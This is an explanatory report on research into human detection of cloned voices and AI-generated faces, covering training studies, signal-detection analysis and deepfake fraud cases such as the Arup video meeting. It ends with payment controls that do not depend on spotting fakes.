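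Some participants first heard five clips that the researchers identified as fake, which raised their scores by about four points on a measure that also accounted for their confidence. The gain in the 2026 game was also four points, and neither result suggests that a listening course would help much. Real phone calls give people even less chance to learn, since someone who wrongly trusts or doubts a caller may not find out for weeks, if ever.

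The other half of the participants heard the same sentence twice, once from the person and once from the machine, and picked out the fake 85.6% of the time. Mai and colleagues point out that real listeners rarely have both versions to compare. A mother knows how her daughter talks, but she has no recording of her daughter saying the same words as the caller.

### Why most alarms would be false

In the game, fakes were at least as common as real clips. Suppose that out of 100,000 phone calls only 100 use a synthetic voice to impersonate someone, and that everyone judges by ear as well as the 2026 players did. (The proportion is invented, since nobody knows the true one.)

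| | Called fake | Accepted as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls | 71 | 29 | 100 |
| Real calls | about 35,900 | about 64,000 | 99,900 |

Listeners would catch 71 impostors and accuse about 35,900 honest callers. If a call sounds fake, the chance that it is fake doubles, but only from one in 1,000 to about one in 500, which is too low for anyone to sensibly hang up. A call that sounds real still has about one chance in 2,200 of being fake.

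Better detection helps less than one might expect. The program tested alongside people in 2026 was right 94.5% of the time. If it made mistakes equally often on real and fake clips, it would flag about 5,500 honest calls, and only about one in 60 of its alarms would be correct. Its makers also warn that such programs often fail on unfamiliar speech systems.

A caller with a fake-sounding voice is more likely to be an impostor if something else about the call is also suspicious. If one in ten callers who demand an urgent transfer is an impostor, a voice that sounds fake raises the chance to about 18%. If half of them are, it raises the chance to about 66%. The caller's request is much stronger evidence than the sound of the voice, and in either case the listener still needs some way to check.

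The example assumes that people who rarely encounter fakes are as good at spotting them as people who encounter them constantly. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 2,215 people and found that the share of fakes had no significant effect on how well people told fake from real. This gives the assumption some support, but an experiment can hardly test a rate of one fake in a thousand, because most participants would never hear one.

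The players were there to judge whether voices were synthetic, but most people answering the phone never ask themselves that, so they don't accuse a third of their callers of being fake. The danger is in training people to question every voice and trust their ears for the answer.

### What listeners say they go by

A course that teaches people what to listen for could start with the reasons listeners already give. Bhatti and colleagues collected these from the 22 Americans who judged their 16 scam-call clips, and divided them into 315 remarks. The largest group, 112, concerned interruptions to the flow of speech: fillers such as "um", hesitations, pauses, stutters and breaths. Another 45 concerned emotion. Listeners mostly took stumbles as a sign of a person and smooth or flat delivery as a sign of a machine.

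The stumbles could not have helped listeners tell the voices apart, because the researchers had written every "uh" and "um" into the scripts that both the human speakers and the synthetic voices read. Of the 22 listeners, 16 thought a synthetic voice calmly warning of a problem at the bank was human, while 15 thought a real man reading the same warning urgently was a machine. One listener decided that a voice must be AI because a bank would use AI for customer service, a reasonable inference but not one based on how the voice sounded.

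These listeners could answer "human", "AI" or "uncertain", and the researchers counted "uncertain" as a mistake. Someone picking at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as reliably below chance, but chance is 50% only for someone who always picks "human" or "AI".

The clip-by-clip results imply that listeners answered "uncertain" between 40 and 70 times out of 352. Without those answers, they were right between 42% and 47% of the time, which is not far from guessing. With only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, one man who sounded stilted could account for the remaining gap. This rough correction also helps explain how such a low score could go with a d′ of about zero. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026),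 which also let people answer "not sure", shows how to handle such replies when calculating d′. It counts a hit or a false alarm only when someone says "AI", so an unsure answer lowers both rates instead of counting as an error in one direction.

Nine of the 22 listeners said they had taken some cybersecurity training. They got an average of 6.4 of the 16 clips right, compared with 6.0 for the whole group. Nine people are too few to show whether the training helped, and their courses probably didn't cover synthetic voices.

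Larger studies have found the same problem with these cues. Participants in Mai and colleagues' study cited pauses, tone and intonation just as readily for wrong answers as for right ones. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) found that 54 Spanish and Japanese listeners relied heavily on the melody of speech and on breathing, and were right 59% of the time. If people cite the same features for right and wrong answers, telling them to pay closer attention to those features is unlikely to help much.

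Training people on features that experts have chosen might do better. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a short course that taught undergraduates about pitch, pauses, audible breath, recording quality and the small bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". Afterwards the students gave fewer unsure answers and correctly classified more of the clips they had been unsure about. Sun, Yang and Lyu call the gains from such training modest. Speech companies are also working to remove the traces that the students learned to listen for.

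### Distraction and reassurance

Two studies from 2026 put listeners in conditions closer to those in which people actually hear voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* tested whether people are worse at detecting cloned voices when they are also doing another task. Thirty volunteers aged 20 to 36 heard clips of four well-known newsreaders and clones of them. During one block of clips, they also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They were right 68% of the time when they only listened and 66% when they also watched the digits, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

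Pressure may still do harm on a scam call. The digit task was so light that 13 of the 30 listeners found it no harder than plain listening, and 6 found it easier. Spotting a 3 after a 1 is also very different from hearing a daughter sob, and earlier experiments with time limits did find that performance fell.

When the same people heard the voices over news footage, accuracy rose to 75%. The researchers suggest that having something to watch may have sharpened attention. But the footage always came last and involved only eight clips per person, so practice or luck may have contributed, though practice had made little difference between the earlier blocks.

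Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested whether context changes what people notice. They asked 47 Americans to act as moderators for a social media site and mark any part of a clip that sounded artificial. Of the 20 clips, 5 were real, 5 were synthetic throughout and 10 mixed the two. They told some participants that the clips came from a promising new technology, and others that a malicious group was targeting the site. Participants saw a pleasant or an unpleasant picture before each clip. They also labeled a random half of the clips as coming from a verified source.

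Participants marked 8.3% of the fully synthetic audio and 3.6% of the fully real audio. This gives a d′ of about 0.4, which means they could hear a slight difference but rarely marked anything. The researchers describe the 8.3% as below chance, but 50% is the wrong standard here because marking a clip took effort and leaving it unmarked didn't.

With all the tests on the same scale, the leaning varies much more than the ability:

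| Test | Fakes caught | Real speech called fake | d′ | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2021 game | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | None |
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 73.0% | 32.2% | 1.07 | Slightly "fake" |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | Slightly "fake" |
| *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, with and without digits | 63% | 30% | 0.86 | Slightly "real" |
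| Erscoi and Kinnunen, share of audio marked | 8.3% | 3.6% | 0.41 | Strongly "real" |

I calculated the d′ values and leanings from the rates in each study. The clips differ between studies, so it would be unwise to rank the listeners, but the leanings are more informative. People who must click one of two buttons split their answers fairly evenly, while people who must take the initiative to object rarely do, even when the researchers have told them to look for fakes. A phone call is closer to the second situation, which is another reason to doubt that the extra false alarms in the 2026 game reflect how people now treat callers.

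None of the three changes to the setting had a clear effect on how much synthetic speech people marked, but the study was too small to rule one out, especially since only 50 of the 152 people who started it passed the attention checks. Without the "verified source" label, people marked about three percentage points more of the synthetic audio. The margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about seven points, which would be roughly a third of what they caught. So the label may have had no effect, or it may have made people considerably less suspicious. Everyone had also been told to look for fakes, which would have weakened any reassurance from the label.

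Participants rated fully synthetic clips as more mechanical and less expressive than real ones, yet did not mark most of that audio as fake. Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest that a listener may feel that something is off and still go along with the caller. The ratings could also reflect audio quality, which people can notice without thinking of AI. But if Erscoi and Kinnunen are right, some people on a scam call already have a faint doubt, and training might achieve more by teaching them what to do about it than by trying to sharpen it.

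## Five minutes of training to spot AI-generated faces

In most of the voice studies, listeners did at least somewhat better than guessing. With some AI-generated faces, people do worse than guessing because they take the generated faces for real and doubt photographs of real people. Training therefore has more to correct with faces than with voices, and researchers have tried several kinds.

Scammers need faces for fake dating profiles, recruiters and financial advisers. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) mentions a count of more than seven thousand X accounts that posted spam using AI-generated profile pictures. A generated portrait has an advantage over a stolen one because a suspicious target can't find its real owner by searching for the image.

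### Faces that look more real than photographs

Nightingale and Farid drew attention to the problem in 2022 with faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one program to produce faces and another to tell them from photographs, and the first improves by learning to produce faces that the second misclassifies. *What you see is not what you get anymore* reports the results. In one experiment, 315 participants sorted real faces from generated ones and were right 48.2% of the time. In another, 219 participants saw typical flaws beforehand and were right 59% of the time.

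Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *AI Hyperrealism*. They tested 124 adults, reanalysed older data, and found that people judged White AI faces to be human more often than photographs of real White people. The White AI faces probably came out best because White faces were heavily over-represented in the generators' training data.

The usual explanation relies on face-space, an idea from face recognition research in which each face is a point whose position depends on features such as the width of the nose and the distance between the eyes. The average face is in the middle, most real faces are fairly near it, and distinctive ones are far out. A generator is trained on many more near-average features than unusual ones, and the training reinforces the imbalance, so its faces cluster near the middle. Viewers find these faces familiar and well proportioned, and take both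 qualities as signs of a real person. They are suspicious of an odd nose or a lopsided smile, although these are more likely to belong to a real person.

That account fits other kinds of generator less well. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people aged 18 to 30 photographs and faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing random noise step by step. Viewers accepted about 74% of the photographs as real and 43% of the fakes, a d′ of 0.85, so there was no hyperrealism. They also rated the fakes as slightly more distinctive than the photographs, the opposite of what face-space predicts. Ivory and colleagues point out that their faces were ethnically mixed, whereas Miller's were all White, so either the generator or the choice of faces could account for the difference.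 They also cite newer work in which closeness to the average did not reliably predict how real a face looked.

Hyperrealism is best seen as a property of some generators and some faces. It is strong in the StyleGAN family of generators, which most training studies have used.

### What the lesson taught

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people on faces generated by StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. The participants included 283 super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of recognising and matching faces and make up perhaps 1 or 2% of the population. The other 381 had typical ability.

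The lesson took about five minutes. Participants saw six generated faces, each with a visible rendering mistake, such as a "middle tooth" or hair that met the face oddly, and a line of text pointing it out. They then judged ten faces, learned after each one whether they had been right, and looked at the six examples again. The test then used 80 new generated faces and 80 photographs from a public collection, and participants had up to ten seconds for each face.

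Gray and colleagues compared people who had taken the lesson with others who hadn't, rather than testing the same people before and after, so "gain" below means a difference between groups. This avoids improvement that comes only from repeating the test, but chance differences between the groups could inflate or shrink the effect. The trained super-recognisers scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some of the screening tests, which, if anything, would understate the lesson's effect.

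### From wrong to guessing

| Group | Fakes caught | Photographs called fake (estimate) | d′ | Leaning (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical viewers, no lesson | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34, towards "real" |
| Typical viewers, lesson | 51% | 49% | 0.07 | None |
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.32, towards "real" |
| Super-recognisers, lesson | 64% | 36% | 0.74 | None |

The third column is approximate because it is calculated from the average d′ and c. The paper gives the d′ of the trained typical viewers as −0.066, but only +0.066 fits both their 51% hit rate and the paper's comparison between the two trained groups. Neither value differs reliably from zero.

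Press accounts have described these results imprecisely. The University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* (2025) gives 51% and 64% as "accuracy" and says a person guessing with closed eyes would score around 50%. Those percentages are the shares of fakes caught, not overall accuracy.

When real photographs mistaken for fakes are counted as errors, typical viewers' overall accuracy rose after training from about 42%, which is below chance, to about 51%, roughly what guessing would produce. Most of the change in the number of fakes they caught came from a greater readiness to say "not real". Super-recognisers benefited much more, catching 23 percentage points more fakes without doubting more real photographs than before.

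Typical viewers without training had a negative d′, which means they could tell real and AI-generated faces apart to some extent but attached the labels the wrong way round. If they had reversed every answer, their d′ would have been +0.49, far better than viewers achieved after the lesson. The lesson apparently taught viewers a useful clue (bad teeth) without removing a misleading one (a pleasant, average face looks real), and the two roughly cancelled out.

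Gray and colleagues ran a second experiment with new participants, who saw a photograph and a fake side by side and had to pick the fake. Because every pair contained one of each, a general tendency to answer "real" or "fake" couldn't affect the score. The lesson still helped, but less than in the first experiment. Typical viewers picked correctly 42% of the time without the lesson and 48% with it, while super-recognisers did so 54% and 64% of the time.

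In the single-face test, detection rose by more than ten points for more than half of the 80 fakes. Gray and colleagues take this as a sign that the lesson didn't depend on a few badly made images, but people who say "not real" more often will catch more of nearly every fake. The paired test gives weaker evidence of a broad improvement, since typical viewers improved by more than ten points on only 30 of the 80 items and got worse on 28.

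### What super-recognisers see

Gray and colleagues predicted that a lesson about rendering mistakes would do little for super-recognisers if their advantage came from already noticing those mistakes. The lesson helped them at least as much as it helped typical viewers. Super-recognisers' d′ was 0.71 higher with the lesson and typical viewers' was 0.56 higher, a difference well within chance. Gray and colleagues therefore argue that super-recognisers were already using some other kind of evidence, and that the lesson let them use rendering mistakes as well.

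Evidence from outside the experiment supports this. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) found that AI faces are more average than real ones and that super-recognisers are sensitive to this difference. The super-recognisers were also less likely than others to treat familiarity as a sign that a face was real.

This inference isn't certain. Super-recognisers may have already been better at spotting flaws, leaving them less to gain, but also have learned more from the lesson, and these effects could offset each other to produce equal gains. The lesson also slowed both groups: typical viewers took about 3.0 seconds per face with it and 1.6 without, and super-recognisers took 4.3 and 2.2. Among trained typical viewers, those who took longer did somewhat better. Telling people to look carefully, without mentioning teeth or hair, might have produced part of the gain, but the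 experiment didn't test this.

### How sure people are

Dunn and colleagues removed faces with obvious visual flaws, then tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people on the rest. According to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*, the super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the others 50.7%, though some of the others beat the super-recognisers. The others were a motivated group who performed above the norm. Against a more typical sample, the super-recognisers' lead was about 15%.

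UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that participants were confident whatever their score. Miller and colleagues had earlier found that the people who made the most mistakes were the most confident.

Other results seem to contradict this. Ivory's viewers gave an average confidence of 3.83 out of 5 when they were right and 3.51 when they were wrong, and Ivory and colleagues say that Dunn's better face recognisers showed the same pattern. Both findings can be true, because Miller compared different people, and a person may be surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones and still be much too sure of both. The type of face probably matters as well. When a fake looks more human than a photograph, a strong impression of humanness pushes viewers towards the wrong answer, so they are more confident when they are wrong. Firefly's faces didn't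 look more human than photographs, so a strong impression was more often correct.

The difficulty with relying on sight to spot a scam is that people are likely to check a profile when they feel unsure, and the most convincing faces don't raise doubts.

Skill with faces barely carries over to voices either. Ivory's participants also judged the voice clones that Lavan and colleagues had used, and performance on faces accounted for only about 2% of the differences between people in performance on voices.

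### What the pooled studies say

Diel and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5% across sound, images, text and video, with a margin of error from 48.9% to 62.1%. For images alone, accuracy was 53.2%. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants, and found an average accuracy of 56.1%. The two overall estimates are nearly identical, but Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance, because their margin of error includes 50%, while Stockner and colleagues conclude that people perform above chance.

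Both reviews also pooled the experiments that tried to improve people's performance. Average accuracy in these experiments was 65.1% in Diel's review, which counts help from AI software and exaggerated "caricature" versions of fakes along with feedback, and 62.2% in Stockner's. The six-point difference from the general average is modest, and it isn't strictly a gain, because these were different experiments with different faces. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies without averaging them and called the results of such interventions mixed. They complain that researchers use measures that can't easily be compared. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether trained people catch more fakes at the expense of mistaking more real faces for fakes, which is the most important question here.

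### Does training just make people suspicious?

In Gray's experiment, false alarms rose by only a few points among typical viewers and not at all among super-recognisers. They rose more in other trials that taught people to look for flaws.

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) showed 184 people 32 images. Halfway through, a random half of the participants had a lesson on examining ears, eyes, hair, skin and background, while the rest were offered a coffee break. Afterwards the trained group caught 79% of the fakes, compared with 58% for the untrained group, but recognised only 63% of the real photographs, compared with 78%. Overall accuracy was 71% for the trained group and 68% for the untrained group. On the scale used here, the trained group's d′ rose from about 0.94 to 1.15, so they became slightly better at telling fakes from photographs,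 but a large part of the lesson's effect was to shift their bias from "real" to "fake".

The gain was almost all on GAN faces, where the share caught rose from 25% to 63%. Participants had already caught 89% of the diffusion faces before the lesson, which left little room for improvement. (Each half of the test had only four fakes of each kind, and one diffusion service supplied all of that sort.)

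Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, found the opposite pattern. They taught 32 American intelligence analysts for half an hour, using 50 AI images and 7 photographs, and tested them on pictures of single people and groups in varied scenes. Accuracy rose 9 points from 72%, mostly because of a 14-point gain on photographs. This may be because the teacher warned against relying on any single clue. But the gain on photographs could be anywhere from less than 1 point to 28, and some of it may come from practice, since every analyst had the lesson between the two tests.

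### Turning the impression round

If people interpret a real signal backwards, a lesson can try to correct that interpretation instead of teaching new clues. Two groups have done this, with much better results than lessons on spotting flaws.

The Southampton team's programme, DISCERN-AI, takes fifteen to twenty minutes. It teaches that well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces are more likely to be fake and memorable ones more likely to be real. It also teaches that a polished, high-quality image is a warning sign, and that smooth skin and smiles aren't useful clues. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with a total of 661 people. In every experiment, untrained participants scored below chance and trained participants scored above it. Two of the experiments used a shortened version of the training, and participants still scored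 above chance when retested after 20 days. According to the University of Southampton, hits went up and false alarms went down, so participants had not just become more suspicious.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) had 45 participants rate about 100 faces, labelled as AI or human, on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Participants had to work out for themselves how each quality differed between AI and human faces. Every participant improved on new faces. In the team's account for general readers, *People can learn to spot AI faces*, average accuracy on one test rose from 40% to 80% after about an hour of practice. Participants' confidence also began to match their accuracy. A Canadian laboratory repeated the experiment online and in person, with similar results.

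The 80% needs careful interpretation because people in that test saw three faces, knew that exactly one was AI, and had to choose it. Guessing would give 33%. Someone looking at a dating profile doesn't have two real faces for comparison or know that a fake is present. The test also doesn't measure false alarms in the ordinary sense, where people suspect a fake when every face is real, because each set included an AI face.

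Both programmes used faces from a single StyleGAN model, the family in which hyperrealism is strongest, so their success is less surprising. When fakes are reliably more average than photographs, and people reliably take averageness as a sign that a face is real, correcting that mistake should produce a large gain. People did not make this mistake with Firefly's faces, so training had no such error to correct.

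### Whether lessons expire

A lesson can fail with time because people forget it or because the fakes change. The evidence on forgetting is fairly good. Gray and colleagues tested people straight after the lesson and acknowledge that they can't call its effect lasting, but Southampton's results after 20 days are encouraging. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, a study with 524 participants, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained people on flaws in images from five generators and retested 342 participants five months later. They found no significant fall in accuracy and no rise in stress. The third or so who did not return may have been the ones who remembered least.

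Change in the fakes is the harder problem. Guo and colleagues examined 100 faces from each generator and recorded how often various mistakes appeared.

| Mistake | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | GRAM-HD | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | None | None |
| Hair merging into skin | 20–50% | Over 50% | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
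| Odd patterns in the skin | 1–20% | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | None |
| Skin too smooth | None | None | None | Over 50% | 1–20% |

The "middle tooth" of Gray's lesson would have been a fair clue to a StyleGAN3 face and no help at all with one from GPT-5. Smooth skin, which the Southampton programme tells people to ignore, is common in Stable Diffusion's faces, and Ivory's viewers did better with Firefly's faces if they reported relying on it. Lessons have even contradicted one another. Rehman's told people that asymmetry might give a fake away, while Dawel's research found that AI faces are the more symmetrical ones. (A different person labelled the images from each generator, so small differences in the table may reflect the labeller, though a gap between "none" and "over 50%" surely doesn't.)

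Scammers can also make the training obsolete sooner. As Amy Dawel says in ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), a fraudster can avoid pictures with obvious faults. Making another face costs nothing. Gray and colleagues cite cautionary research on morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the document. Training helped when the researchers left blurred hair and jawlines in the images, but it had no effect when another team removed those flaws and taught subtler signs such as smooth skin.

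Newer generators are not always harder to spot than older ones, however, so the simplest version of the expiry argument is wrong. Guo and colleagues found that images from more advanced models weren't necessarily harder to detect, and Rehman's participants caught far more diffusion faces than GAN faces. A new generator can render teeth better than an older one but skin worse. Old lessons therefore lose value without necessarily leaving people helpless, and someone has to keep writing new ones. Guo's participants tended to gain more from lessons on one generator than from general ones, which is a problem for public education because the target of a scam doesn't know what software made the picture. The GPT-5 images came from a system that OpenAI released in August 2025, over a year before the study appeared.

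Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions of a face will remain useful cues for longer than flaws in the teeth and ears. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that a system that learns from millions of pictures composes a typical face, so blandness comes from the method and an update won't remove it. That is plausible, but Ivory's results are the best evidence against it so far, because the Firefly faces were not blander than the photographs. Users of text-driven generators can also ask for distinctive features, such as a crooked nose. The Australian team says it has not yet tested whether its training works on faces from other generators.

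### What a correct answer would be worth

Suppose one in ten profile pictures on a dating site is AI-generated. If a typical viewer who has just had Gray's lesson judges a picture to be fake, the chance that it is fake rises from 10% to a little over 10%. For a trained super-recogniser, it rises to about 16%. Both figures are based on tests taken within minutes of the lesson, using the kind of fake it covered.

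These findings are about faces of strangers who don't exist. A scammer posing as a particular person needs a picture that looks like them, and *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that ChatGPT can now make such pictures of celebrities, probably most convincingly for those with the most photographs online.

Scammers may not need AI for the picture, either, since many false profiles use stolen photographs of real people. A target who had mastered the training would correctly judge the face to be real, and might trust the profile more because of it.

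## The Arup video meeting: seeing colleagues as proof

In January 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message that he correctly suspected was phishing. He then joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues, and went on to send the scammers about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). Unlike Deborah Del Mastro, who never doubted her caller, he was suspicious at first, but he lost his doubt because joining the meeting felt like checking.

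### From the first message to the last transfer

The worker received the message in mid-January, according to Kong's *'Everyone looked real'*. It appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer (CFO) in Britain and concerned a secret transaction. The worker had a "moment of doubt", Global News reports, because the email looked like a phishing attempt. The sender then invited him to a video call. He still had doubts when he joined, according to China Daily (2024), but they faded when he saw the CFO and several colleagues on the screen.

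The Standard describes a meeting of four to six staff in which the "CFO" spent most of the time giving instructions and then left in a hurry. More orders came by instant message. Within a week the worker had made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. Police told RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, that he learned the truth only when he spoke to head office. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that police received a report on 29 January.

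The police didn't name the company, but Arup identified itself as the victim that May, the South China Morning Post reported. "We can confirm that fake voices and images were used," a spokesperson told Fortune (2024). Arup would not confirm the size of the loss, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*, so the HK$200 million figure comes from the police.

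Everyone in the meeting except the worker was fake. Baron Chan, the police officer who presented the case, said he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add voices. The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, states as fact that the worker and the fraudster never interacted during the meeting, because the fraudster had prepared all of it beforehand.

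RTHK's report mentions genuine online conferences as the source material for the fakes, which could mean that somebody had access to internal recordings, while the government's reply mentions only public clips. The Standard reports that the scammers also invited other employees and held one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff. Those calls may have been live. It isn't clear why only one person seems to have paid, or whether anyone besides the worker had to approve the transfers. The police were still investigating that June.

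### How the meeting removed a correct suspicion

The video call would have confirmed the email the worker doubted no matter who had written it, because the sender had also chosen the channel and supplied everyone on the call. Yet a video call looks like a second, better source of evidence, and people who doubt a message are often told to speak to the sender.

The number of faces probably made this worse. Suppose the worker gave the email a 10% chance of being genuine, and thought each familiar face ten times as likely to appear in a real meeting as in a fake one. If five faces were five independent pieces of evidence, they would raise that 10% to more than 99.99%. But someone who can fake one colleague can fake five, so together they are worth little more than one, which gives about 53%. And if faking a colleague is as easy as cloning a voice was for Barrington and colleagues, whose listeners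 accepted clones almost as often as real speakers, the figure barely moves, from 10% to about 12%. (The first two numbers are invented. The error they illustrate is counting one operator as five witnesses.)

The supposed CFO's rank protected the recording from questions. Almost any question that needed a specific reply would have exposed it, but a junior employee listening to a busy CFO is unlikely to ask one. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector, told The Standard that subordinates generally don't interrupt their bosses, and that scammers claim to be swamped and leave straight after giving orders so that victims don't ask for clarification. The Hong Kong police also suggest asking the other person to turn their head and watching for distortions. A recording would fail this test even without visible distortions, because the person on the screen wouldn't turn.

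A recording can still seem to respond to the victim. In May 2026 a businessman in Singapore joined a Zoom meeting about the Straits of Hormuz with what appeared to be the country's president, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and foreign officials. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes footage of the call that the police later obtained. The fake Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks, so the scammers had prepared that line for him. They had also sent a forged letter promising that the government would repay any funding within 15 business days, according to Fintech News Singapore. The Star's *Victim loses at least S$4.9mil in scam involving deepfakes* (2026) reports that he transferred at least S$4.9 million.

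The police found that the speech didn't match the speakers' lips, that the background was distorted, and that all the sound came through a single account. The single account is a good clue because it depends on how the scammers ran the call, not on how well the software generates faces, but scammers can easily avoid it by logging in more accounts. The police could also replay the footage, while the victim saw it once and believed his head of state was on the call.

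### The question about a book

Also in 2024, an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages claiming to be from the carmaker's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to Motor1, the unfamiliar number made him suspicious, but the impostor had an explanation ready when they spoke by phone. The voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, and the caller pressed the executive to help with an urgent, confidential deal.

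According to Fortune (2024), the executive began to notice slight mechanical intonations. "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," he said, and he asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, *Decalogue of Complexity* by Alberto Felice De Toni. The call ended at once. The story comes from unnamed people familiar with the call, and Ferrari declined to comment.

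The intonations he heard helped him only by giving him a reason to ask. He didn't have to decide whether they proved anything, and if he had been wrong, he would have been briefly embarrassed in front of a man he knew well. The Arup worker had a stronger reason for doubt, since the first email already looked like phishing, but relied on a meeting the scammers ran to settle it.

Asking about a book, as the Ferrari executive did, might not have helped the Arup worker. The executive shared recent, private memories with his chief executive, but a finance worker in Hong Kong may have had none with a CFO in Britain. Like a code word, the question also fails if the attacker has learned the answer or the real boss has forgotten it. It is a good improvisation for people who know each other, but large companies need a check that works between strangers.

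### Faces on a screen in the laboratory

The worker's mistake would be easier to understand if video gave him good evidence. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and software tell real faces from fake ones, first in still pictures and then in video.

In the first experiment, 2,203 students at the University of Florida each rated 200 faces on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half were photographs and half were StyleGAN2 faces without visible faults. In the second, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of strangers talking, half of them manipulated, and rated each face in a similar way. About half of these students watched with sound and the rest without. The researchers ran two detection programs on each set, and the table gives the results of the better one.

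| | Fakes caught | Real items accepted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces, students | 31% | 67% | 49% |
| Still faces, best program | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Video clips, students | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Video clips, best program | 83% | 14% | 49% |

The weaker programs scored 79% on stills and 39% on video. The students' sensitivity (d′) was about zero for stills and about 0.7 for video, close to that of Barrington's listeners with cloned voices. The researchers used the full ratings to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen real item was rated higher than a randomly chosen fake. This was 0.53 for stills and 0.67 for video, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

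The researchers suggest that movement gives people extra clues that software uses less well. That may be so, but the reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best video program called 86% of the real clips fake and could hardly tell real from fake. The researchers deliberately left out programs trained on the same collection of clips, and they acknowledge that this may understate what software can do. The test was a fair measure of how old detectors cope with unfamiliar material, but it is weak evidence that people are better than machines at video in general. Experts quoted in The Standard advised the public to upload suspicious videos to free detection websites, and these results are a reason not to rely on those sites.

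Students who did better on video tended to score higher on a test of analytical thinking, report less positive mood and be more comfortable with technology, but each of these links was tiny. The full statistical model explained about 10% of the differences between students, and most of that probably came from other factors, such as age or whether the clip had sound. No trait predicted performance on still faces. So a company couldn't rely on personality to choose payment staff who would see through a fake meeting.

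The Arup meeting was harder than the experiment in most respects. The students, like the listeners in the voice tests, were there to judge whether the clips were real. Nobody in the clips was their boss or wanted anything from them, and they had no memory of the real person to fill in what the picture left out. The clips also came from a 2020 collection built mainly by altering or swapping faces. In Hong Kong, if Baron Chan is right, the scammers added voices to real footage of the executives, so a worker who studied the CFO's face might have been looking at his actual CFO.

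Unlike a clip, a live meeting lets people ask questions. The scammers had to remove that advantage, and the hurried ending did so.

### Controls that don't depend on spotting a fake

Even at the students' rate, employees would accept half of all fake meetings and suspect a quarter of real colleagues. Payment controls avoid the problem because staff check whether the order and the bank account are genuine, without having to judge a face.

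The first is a call-back. Before paying, someone rings the person who supposedly gave the order, using a number from the company's own directory. A conversation with head office ended the Arup fraud after 15 payments. The same conversation before the first payment would have prevented all of them.

A second control is to have somebody outside the meeting confirm who owns any new account, using information the caller didn't supply. The Arup money went to five local accounts that had presumably never received payments from the firm for such a purpose, so this check would have stalled the transfers. It also stops frauds that don't use deepfakes. Mothership's *Scammers tricked S'pore-based firm CEO into authorising S$46.5 million transfer* (2026) describes how a Singapore commodity firm sent US$6.6 million to Oman in April 2026 because of an email from a "supplier" whose address had two letters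 transposed. The genuine supplier said the next day that it had not changed its bank account, which a phone call before the transfer would have established.

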